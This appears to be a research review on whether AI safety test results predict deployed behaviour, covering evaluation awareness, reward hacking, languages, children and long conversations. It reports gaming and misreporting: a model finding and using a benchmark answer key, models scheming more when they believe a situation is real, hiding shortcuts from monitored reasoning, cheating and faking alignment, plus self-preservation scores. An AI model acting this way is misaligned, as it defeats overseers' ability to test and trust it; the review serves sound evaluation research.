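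In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next series. But when it simulated both models with the July method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop must come from changes in how OpenAI simulates and grades conversations.

The July report compares one simulation with another so that errors common to both cancel out. It predicts that, with GPT-5.6, disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and unsafe replies about mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, and the median error was 1.2-fold. This suggests that the test software matches the live software more closely than before, but GPT-5.5 was already in use, so the result doesn't show whether the forecasts for GPT-5.6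 were right.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, welcomes the shift in testing from hard prompts to ordinary traffic. He cares less about whether someone can trick a model into making hateful statements than about how rare such statements are in practice. His argument is good when each instance does little harm. A low average rate is less reassuring when a single instance would be serious, and OpenAI still uses hard prompts and deliberate attacks alongside simulation.

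OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of the company's staff using the model for coding tasks. Across more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about its internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers, because staff and customers use the model differently.

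## What if the system can tell a test from real use?

All of these forecasts assume that a model answers a replayed message as it would answer the same message from a live user. If the model can tell the two apart, response similarity may not hold even when the tested and target settings present the same situations.

A model can tell a test from real use by a cue the testers never considered, such as wording that resembles an exam question. People sorting cases into kinds may group two requests to delete a database together, while the model treats one as a test and the other as real use. The testers would then be using the failure rate on requests the model treats as tests to forecast the rate in real use.

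Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example with invented numbers. A model schemes, or covertly works against its instructions, in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If being in a test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. Test results can still support some claims. A model that does something harmful in a test has shown that it can do so under those conditions. The test rate is also an upper limit on the rate in use if the test makes the behaviour more likely than ordinary use does.

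### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise a test, or to reason as though it were in one. The term covers findings of very different importance. A model may label transcripts correctly when asked, it may write during a task that the task looks like a test, or it may behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. Only the last of these is enough on its own to make test results misleading. A driver who notices a speed camera but was already under the limit doesn't slow down, so the camera records the driver's normal speed.

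Anthropic's written principles allow its Claude models to point out a suspected test but encourage them to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case in which recognition did change behaviour. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the form of the questions which test it was, then found the answer key and used it. Its score was therefore a poor guide to how well it does research when there is no answer key to find.

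A model can behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that ordinary training can produce this behavior. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a task that it can finish only by breaking a safety rule, and loses 50 points if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, the agent gains 5 points on average by breaking the rule. If the monitor catches 90%, the agent loses 35 on average. An agent that can distinguish task training, where the monitor misses many violations, from alignment training, where it misses few, can learn to follow the rule only in alignment training. This is a theoretical argument, so it doesn't show how often real training has this effect.

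### Measurements for GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in about 300,000 real conversations, a similar number of simulated ones, and six groups of conventional tests. They measured it in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled each finished transcript as ordinary use or a test. The other two measures used monitors on the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. One monitor flagged statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, and the other flagged reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade it.

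| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.84–29% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

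These figures count against conventional tests. Of about 10,000 transcripts from tests for scheming, the detector mistook roughly one for real use. If GPT-5.2 behaved differently whenever a situation seemed real, those tests would contain about one example of that behaviour. But the detector was asked to look for tests, and GPT-5.2 may not draw the same distinction while working on a task. In the tests for reward hacking, the detector recognised every transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2 stated that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of them.

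Simulated conversations are much more convincing, and the detector mistook about 95% of them for real use. GPT-5.2 might still be able to distinguish a replay from a live conversation, because the detector was choosing only between ordinary use and a test. A detector trained to find traces of the replay software might have succeeded more often.

### Reading awareness from internal activity

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so researchers look for signs in the numbers it computes internally. They give it pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test or real use, and average the differences in its internal activity. They use this average as a probe, which scores a new prompt by how far the model's activity lies in the direction of the test prompts.

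In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They applied the best one to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set. Classifiers based only on a prompt's length or special characters did much worse, which suggests that the probe was not just picking up a difference in style.

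Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, repeated the exercise on six open models from four families. Given one benchmark prompt and one real user's prompt, the best probe for each model rated the benchmark prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model's answer would express awareness of being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was weaker than the best correlation from a random direction in the model's activity. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness.

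But when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the "test" side, the model wrote about being in a test more often. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes, even though it is a poor predictor of what the model will write on a given occasion. A developer who checks only the written reasoning may miss most cases where the model recognises a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's own internal readings also showed signs that the model recognized a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive commands, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

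### Does awareness change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model thinks it is being tested while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this by editing a model's written reasoning. Hobbhahn (2025), in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and less common when they added such thoughts. The tests therefore understated how often the model would misbehave when it thought a situation was real.

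The same project trained models to scheme less, and their covert behaviour fell. But Hobbhahn says some of the training also at least doubled how often OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being in a test. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence on behaviour as mixed, and cite work by Knecht and others (2026) that found only a limited causal effect. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence suggesting that it was in real use restored 83% of the lost accuracy, whereas pushing its internal activity along the probe's direction restored less than 5%. The added sentence may have weakened the original instruction, so the result isn't clear evidence about awareness.

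Developers now publish figures on models' awareness of being tested, but the figures don't establish how much that awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. For the system card, an AI investigator with access to readings of the model's internals reviewed transcripts from automated alignment tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

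As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% could include many choices that the model would have made anyway, but it could also include the choices that made the model look safe. To find out, Anthropic would need to suppress the awareness and run the same cases again.

According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined in 2026 to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

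### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Developers can remove exam-style wording and other obvious cues from tests. Some safety researchers argue that one difference between tests and real use will always remain, which they call the safe-to-dangerous shift. Their argument has five steps.

1. Before release, a developer doesn't know whether a system is safe, so a responsible test has to limit the harm it can do.
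2. A useful deployment has to let the system affect the world, which usually gives it some ability to cause harm.
3. Tests and deployments therefore differ in how much harm is possible, however realistic the tests look.
4. A sufficiently capable system could detect this difference, at least some of the time.
5. A system disposed to misbehave only when its actions have real effects could use the difference to behave well in every test and badly in some deployments.

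A system can pass every test and still misbehave in deployment, even if it can't always tell the two apart. If it misbehaves only when it is almost certain that a situation is real, it will mistake many real uses for tests and behave well in them. But over a billion uses, some may look more real than any test did, and the system could misbehave in those.

Measuring a new model's awareness before release has the same problem, because researchers would have to place the model in a dangerous deployment to find out whether it can tell that deployment from a test.

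The first three steps are hard to dispute for agents, though the amount of possible harm varies. The fourth depends on how capable the system is and how good the tests are. The fifth assumes a fairly consistent disposition, since a model whose behaviour varies haphazardly would probably misbehave in some tests. The argument shows that good test results can't rule out such a system, but not that any current model is one.

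### Which systems do the replies cover?

The easiest check is to run the same case twice, once presented as a test and once as ordinary work, and compare the results. Because both versions are harmless, the comparison can detect a model that reacts to the appearance of a test, but not one that reacts to how much harm it could do.

Replaying real conversations answers the argument better for chatbots. When a model writes a single reply, it doesn't see what the reply leads to. If the developer reproduces the software exactly, a replayed message can be identical to a live one, so the model has no difference to detect. This works for models that answer in text and have roughly the same capabilities as their predecessors, though it won't reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample.

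Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on what their tools return, and letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

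A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It was wrong 11.6% of the time without those aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. This reply applies to coding agents whose files the developer has saved, as long as they are no better than the judge at spotting a simulation. The simulation is likely to be less realistic when a new model takes a very different path from the old one, because there are fewer real results to copy. An agent with new permissions has no old sessions to replay.

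Another proposal is to have trusted experts, helped by AI tools, work in both the test environment and a real one with dangerous permissions, and try to identify which is which. If they failed, a model of roughly expert human ability would probably fail too. The proposal is expensive, and models may notice patterns in text that people don't. It also offers no assurance about systems much more capable than the experts.

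Developers can also use settings between a harmless test and full deployment. A company might give an agent real work but only permissions whose worst outcome it could tolerate, such as changing files that have backups. Because the work is real, the company may see the problem if the agent behaves worse in real use than in tests. This approach can detect misbehaviour that grows gradually with a system's permissions, but not a system that behaves well until it can do serious harm.

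### Written reasoning as a marker

Developers can't observe full deployment in advance, so they also rely on indirect markers, such as what a model writes in its reasoning or what a probe detects. These markers play the same role as bridging biomarkers in children's medicine. Training can improve a marker without improving the model's behaviour, just as a drug can improve a biomarker without helping the patient.

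Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example. In training, Google penalised reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a good score, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, the frequency of terms related to shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

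If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The marker failed because the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a shortcut that the model doesn't mention still earns its reward without the penalty. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

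The same could happen to stated awareness. A developer who penalised a model for mentioning tests might get one that recognises them just as often but doesn't say so. Hobbhahn sees no clear solution that avoids this risk. A probe could fail in the same way if developers trained a model to score well on it.

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any penalty. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or skip important steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model can do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Models also differ in how far they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, but that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it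 didn't exist yet.

Lack of access to written reasoning also limited *Propensity Inference* (2026), which analyses stated awareness for only some of its models.

A developer therefore has to check a marker for each new model, using evidence that doesn't depend on the marker. Google could do this for shortcuts because the shortcuts left traces in the solutions. The equivalent check for awareness is whether models that mention tests more often also behave worse in real use. A developer can't run that check on a new model before release, because the model has no record of real use yet.

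## When does evidence from one group of users hold for another?

Even a model that can't tell a test from real use may do well in tests and badly in use, because the tests used different people or invented prompts. A company might test a chatbot in English and then release it in Japan, or test it on written medical cases and then offer it to patients. If the model and its software stay the same, any change in the failure rate must come from what users write, how long they keep writing, or how the replies affect them.

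### Another language

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) describes a safety instruction that worked in English but appeared to backfire in Japanese. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by a treatment.) In each simulation, ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B played people in a residential facility, where events escalated from social friction to sexual coercion and punishment of anyone who resisted. The instruction was to refuse to take part in coercion and to protect vulnerable people, and Fukui varied how many of the ten copies received it.

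A keyword search then scored each conversation. Sexual content raised the score, as did private thoughts, which the copies wrote in brackets or between asterisks. Protective language lowered it. Fukui treats a higher score as a sign of a more troubled group.

The table shows how many standard deviations the score changed when all ten copies had the instruction instead of none. A negative number is an improvement.

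| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next | −0.62 | −0.14 |

Only Llama got worse in Japanese. Fukui also ran 1,174 simulations with Llama in 16 languages. The score fell in eight languages and rose in the other eight, with the largest rises in Dutch, Italian and French. But the rise was not statistically significant when Fukui analysed those eight languages together, so the instruction may have had no effect in many of them.

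There are other reasons to be careful with this result. Every group received the instruction in English, so the Japanese-speaking copies may have followed it less well just because it was in a foreign language. The difference between the two sets of languages came from the private thoughts, and neither sexual content nor protective language differed significantly. At the point of forced intimacy, Japanese-speaking copies with the instruction refused 74% of the time, compared with 37% for English-speaking ones. The study shows that English results can be a poor guide to Japanese ones, but "backfire" is a strong word for what happened.

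Larger evaluations also find safety differences between languages, but these don't always favor English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million replies to harmful requests in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations from five model families, many of them the same model at different randomness settings. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family, were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this gap, because the Grok models rarely failed to understand the request.

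Zhang and colleagues fitted a model in which the chance of a safe reply rises with

(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)

Here θ is how robust the AI model is in English, and β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English. The other three terms adjust for the new language: δ for this AI model, γ for requests in general, and τ for this particular request. If all three were zero, the English results would carry over unchanged.

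The adjustments weren't zero, but results from some languages helped predict results in others. When the researchers left out one language, their model ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This tests ranking, so it doesn't show that the model would correctly predict the overall failure rate in a new language.

Translation can also change the request itself. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", a harmless request that an AI model can answer without failing a safety test.

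*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of language from that of local context. The researchers translated 1,235 requests for dangerous help, such as with weapons or fraud, from English into Korean. For 670 of the requests, they also made versions that replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones. Models gave less harmful help in Korean than in English, although in some models the Korean institutions partly cancelled this effect. Most of the requests used tricks such as role-play to get past a model's safeguards. Without these tricks, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe. Part of the apparent safety in Korean may therefore come from the tricks working less well in translation.

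Some headline figures may overstate the problem. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports that safety judgments on the same prompts agreed across 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time. If that means all 12 languages had to agree, even a fairly consistent model would score low. A model that independently gives its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would give the same verdict in all 12 for only about 12% of prompts.

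When only the language of a request differs, the criterion that fails is response similarity. A few hundred requests in the target language could serve as bridging evidence if native speakers write them and the developer compares the replies with those to matched English requests. Each request needs several runs because Zhang and colleagues found that replies varied more in languages with little training text. An existing multilingual test set may not provide this check. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined about 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims to cover many languages were often wrong when it checked each language separately.

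### From written cases to patients

In an Oxford-led randomised trial, Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to work through medical scenarios. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group had no AI. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of them. Participants who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, as *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) also reports, and did no better than the control group.

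A written case contains the facts that matter, but someone with a headache may not know that a stiff neck is important, and may not mention it unless the chatbot asks. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the models had enough medical knowledge to ask, but that their training didn't encourage it. Situation similarity failed because the test cases didn't include vague or incomplete accounts. The two figures also measure different things, since a user can ignore or misread a correct answer. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from missing facts and how much from misunderstood advice.

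Even a study of 30 people using the chatbot would have revealed a gap this large. If ten of them had found the right condition, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 17% to 53%, far below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a later test, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, of whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommends the right level of care. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) when the scenario included friends or family who played down the symptoms, and the change was mostly towards less urgent care. Real patients often pass on such opinions, which a standard exam question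 wouldn't include.

That test also used written cases, so applying its failure rates to real patients is an extrapolation too. A replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of the measured failure to the format of the test. A developer who assumed that real patients would get equally bad advice might be too pessimistic.

The hospital study in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* avoids much of this uncertainty. The researchers froze the chatbot before enrolling patients, so the system couldn't change during the trial. They then randomly assigned patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it before seeing a specialist. Comparing the first two groups shows whether staff support makes a difference. But the main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and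 ease of communication, which provide little evidence about rare harms. The trial also excluded people under 20 and people with psychological disorders, so it provides no direct evidence about either group.

### Children and people in distress

A chatbot may answer a child's question just as it would an adult's, which can be a problem. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), Arif, Borah and Mihalcea wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. They put each question to 13 models in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with hints in the wording, and with an instruction that gave the child's age. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 5, using criteria from developmental psychology.

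With no sign of a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Hints raised the scores by 0.89 points on average. Stating the age raised them by 1.67, and every model then scored above 3.8. The low scores are partly due to the method, because the judge applied standards for children even when the models had no information that a child was asking, but real children don't always reveal their age either. The most common fault was an answer unsuited to the child's age, but some faults were more serious. In 24.6% of 65 replies to children whom a family member might be harming, the model told the child to turn to a parent or other relative without any caution about which one.

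A model can respond to children in the same way it responds to adults who use the same words and still be unsafe for the children, much as antidepressants at adult doses affected young patients differently. The situations are not similar, because the opportunity for harm depends on who is reading. A developer could get bridging evidence by giving the model questions that children typically ask, with and without age information, and asking child development specialists to judge the replies.

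*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates from 2% to 58% across seven leading models. Only four of its 12 categories concern children who use a chatbot themselves, and the other eight cover people who want to exploit children. A developer who wants evidence about child users would have to report results for those four categories separately.

Most of these tests use invented questions or simulated children. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) found that safety scores fell by up to 11.5% when models talked to simulated young children instead of simulated adolescents. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tested 13 open models, states that its scores don't establish that a model is suitable for unsupervised use by adolescents. Such tests can show that a model is unready, but good results still need to be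 checked with real young people.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company had historically set one ideal behaviour for all users. The company had since added protections for users it knew to be under 18, and it announced parental controls. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) described work on a system to predict whether a user is under 18. Results from Arif and colleagues suggest that such a system could help a great deal, but a child it mistook for an adult would still get answers meant for adults.

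Chatbots can miss signs of mental illness even when the user has a teen account. Researchers and psychiatrists posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). They used teen accounts on every service except Claude, which requires users to be adults. The chatbots often missed signs of conditions such as psychosis and eating disorders, although they had become better at handling explicit statements about suicide. The published findings are mostly descriptive and don't include failure rates, so they are better evidence of which kinds of failure occur than of how common each one is.

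Adults in distress are hard to represent in tests because they send so few of a chatbot's messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five, too few to affect an average or support a conclusion about these users.

OpenAI therefore runs separate tests on difficult conversations. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, its updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. OpenAI decided to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests only with this update. The earlier tests had covered suicide and self-harm, but apparently that wasn't enough to ensure good responses to someone with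 delusions.

The company also estimated that unsatisfactory replies about mental health fell by 65% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, depending on the topic. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so any measured failure rate depends partly on who judges the replies.

### Longer conversations with the same user

Safety evidence from short conversations can also fail to hold for long ones, even with the same user. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked best in common, short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

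Exposure similarity fails here. Like a trial of a single dose, a test with one message and one reply provides little evidence about the effects of repeated exposure. The people who talk to a chatbot the longest may also be those who most need its safeguards.

By October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a test built from long conversations that it expected to cause failures. Common Sense Media tested four chatbots, including the updated ChatGPT, and found that performance across them got much worse in longer conversations. These results are compatible because OpenAI's published comparison concerned requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm, whereas Common Sense Media's test used psychiatrists' scenarios covering 13 conditions, with symptoms that emerged gradually. Evidence that a safeguard lasts through a long conversation about one danger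 may not hold for another.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

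OpenAI also found that warning signs can be spread over several conversations. ChatGPT can now keep short notes on serious safety concerns for a limited time and use them in later chats. A test can't show whether these notes work if it starts every conversation without history, however long each conversation is. The relevant exposure may therefore be a user's whole recent history rather than a single conversation.

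To collect bridging evidence, a developer could place the same final message after 5, 50 and 200 earlier messages. If the earlier messages are about cooking, a change in the reply suggests that length itself weakens the safeguard. If the safeguard weakens only after many messages about despair, the content is probably responsible. The longest test should be at least as long as the longest conversation the product allows.

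### Where evidence has carried over

In part of the Korean study, English results were a fairly good guide to safety in Korean. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks from the requests, closed models gave slightly less harmful help in Korean than in English. A developer who relied on the English results would have slightly overestimated the risk in Korean, which is the safer mistake. With open models, the developer would have underestimated the risk. The result for closed models may not extend to other languages, since Zhang and colleagues found that GPT models, which are also closed, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. English results may therefore be a reasonable starting point for a closed model in Korean, but they are weaker evidence for languages with little training text.

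The evidence on children's questions is similar. Arif and colleagues translated their questions into three languages. Scores in Hindi did not differ significantly from those in English, although smaller models did much worse. Scores in Urdu were significantly lower. But none of the models had scored well in English without age information, so even where the English results held in another language, they supported only a modest claim about safety.

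These comparisons suggest that evidence carries over best when the right response doesn't depend on who is asking. A model should refuse to help almost any user build a bomb, in any language. But the right answer to a question about chest pain or sex depends on the person, so a good reply to one user may be harmful to another.

The evidence also holds only if the new users give the model the information it needs and keep their conversations within the tested length. The developer should test the exact model it plans to release with a sample from the new group, because the direction of the language effect differed between model families. If a small part of that group could be seriously harmed, the developer has to test that part separately.

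Suppose a company has tested a banking chatbot with English-speaking adults and wants to offer it to adults in Korea. If a few hundred Korean requests, including some about local banks and scams, produced similar results, the company could reasonably rely on much of its English evidence. The Korean test would add almost no evidence about whether the chatbot is safe for 12-year-olds, because it covered a change in language, not age.

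## When does evidence from one task hold for another?

Suppose the bank keeps the same customers but wants its chatbot, which until now has only explained how to transfer money, to make the transfers itself. The bank has thousands of test results for explanations but none for transfers, so it has no failure rate for the new task to put into the mix-times-rate formula.

The old results would still be relevant if good behaviour on both tasks came from the same disposition, meaning a lasting tendency such as reluctance to act against a customer's interests. The chatbot must have this disposition, its good test results must have depended on it, and it must also guide how the chatbot handles transfers. A chatbot that had learned only to refuse messages mentioning fraud could pass the same tests without having the disposition.

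### A general factor

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) found some evidence of a common disposition. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user who claims experience with start-ups presses the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Another AI model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, where 5 is exemplary. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.84.

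Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. The correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive in 95.3% of cases and averaged 0.54. When measurements rise and fall together, researchers can summarise them with a general factor, a single score that captures as much as possible of what they share. Psychologists do the same with intelligence tests, because people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at others.

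Petrova and Burden applied principal component analysis to 37 behaviour scores from 24 models. They first rescaled the scores so that each behaviour had the same average and spread across the models. The method then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Each rescaled behaviour contributes one unit of variance, for a total of 37. The top weighted sum accounted for 22.28 units, or 60.2%, and the next for only 7.8%. In random data, the top sum would exceed 5.34 units only about 5% of the time.

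The factor accounts for about 93% of the differences between models in strategic deception, but about 5% in sandbagging, or hiding an ability. These shares are the squares of the behaviours' loadings (0.963 and 0.232), which are their correlations with the factor. Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on sandbagging, so there were few differences to account for.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with high general scores show less self-preserving behaviour. But if 5 means good conduct on every behaviour, a negative loading means that models that behaved better elsewhere did slightly worse on self-preservation. On either reading, the factor accounts for only about 1% of the differences in self-preservation scores, so a developer who wants to know whether a model would resist being shut down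 has to test that directly.

### Why the factor doesn't show consistency

A correlation across models describes how models compare with one another, so it can be perfect even if every model behaves much worse on one task than on another. Suppose three models fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of coding tasks, and on 10%, 20% and 30% of email tasks. The correlation is 1, but using a model's coding failure rate to predict its email failure rate would give an estimate ten times too low.

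Some models in the study had gaps of this sort between their scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the highest overall score, averaged 4.88 on safety but only 4.03 on robustness to adversarial users. Mistral Large 3 averaged 3.84 on accepting human oversight but 2.39 on not manipulating users.

The factor may also have a cause other than a common disposition, since developers may train for all these behaviours at once, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge. If a school teaches maths and French well, its pupils will get good marks in both, but those marks are no guide to how they would do in Chinese if nobody teaches it. Likewise, a model's general score may predict little about a task that its developer never trained it for.

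More capable models also tended to behave better. The general score had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of capability, so capability accounts for about half of the variation in the score. The sample of 24 models is small for an analysis of 37 behaviours, especially since several come from the same developer.

The result is most useful for choosing between models. If one model scores far above another on many behaviours, it will probably also do better on a similar, untested behaviour. The bank could use this to decide which model to try first, but it still wouldn't know how often that model would make a bad transfer.

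### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training experiments can show more directly whether a model's behavior on one task is connected to its behavior on another. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on matched control data did not have this effect.

The finding suggests that a model's behaviour in one area is linked to its behaviour in others, as it would be if a common disposition shaped both. But it supports extrapolating from bad behaviour more than from good. A developer who sees a model deliberately write insecure code has reason to distrust its medical advice. Good code is weaker evidence that the advice can be trusted, because the model may have become worse in an area that the coding tests don't cover.

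In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust the effect is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At regular intervals, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

Training on risky advice made the model give harmful answers to the unrelated questions. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to stop this, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have little effect. But this apparent recovery came largely from the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could make the model give harmful answers again. The result was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that good behaviour spreads easily and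 lasts.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, but their results weaken the evidence that a small amount of good training on one subject reliably improves behaviour on others. They tested only one model, so they haven't shown that emergent misalignment is rare or unimportant.

They also ran a standard test of whether a model helps with harmful requests, and it showed no strong sign of the change. The model was answering harmless questions badly but handled harmful ones much as before. A company that adapted a model to its own financial documents and then checked only whether it still refused dangerous requests could miss this kind of damage.

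Learning to cheat may affect a model's other behavior in a similar way. The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage* reports that Anthropic gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

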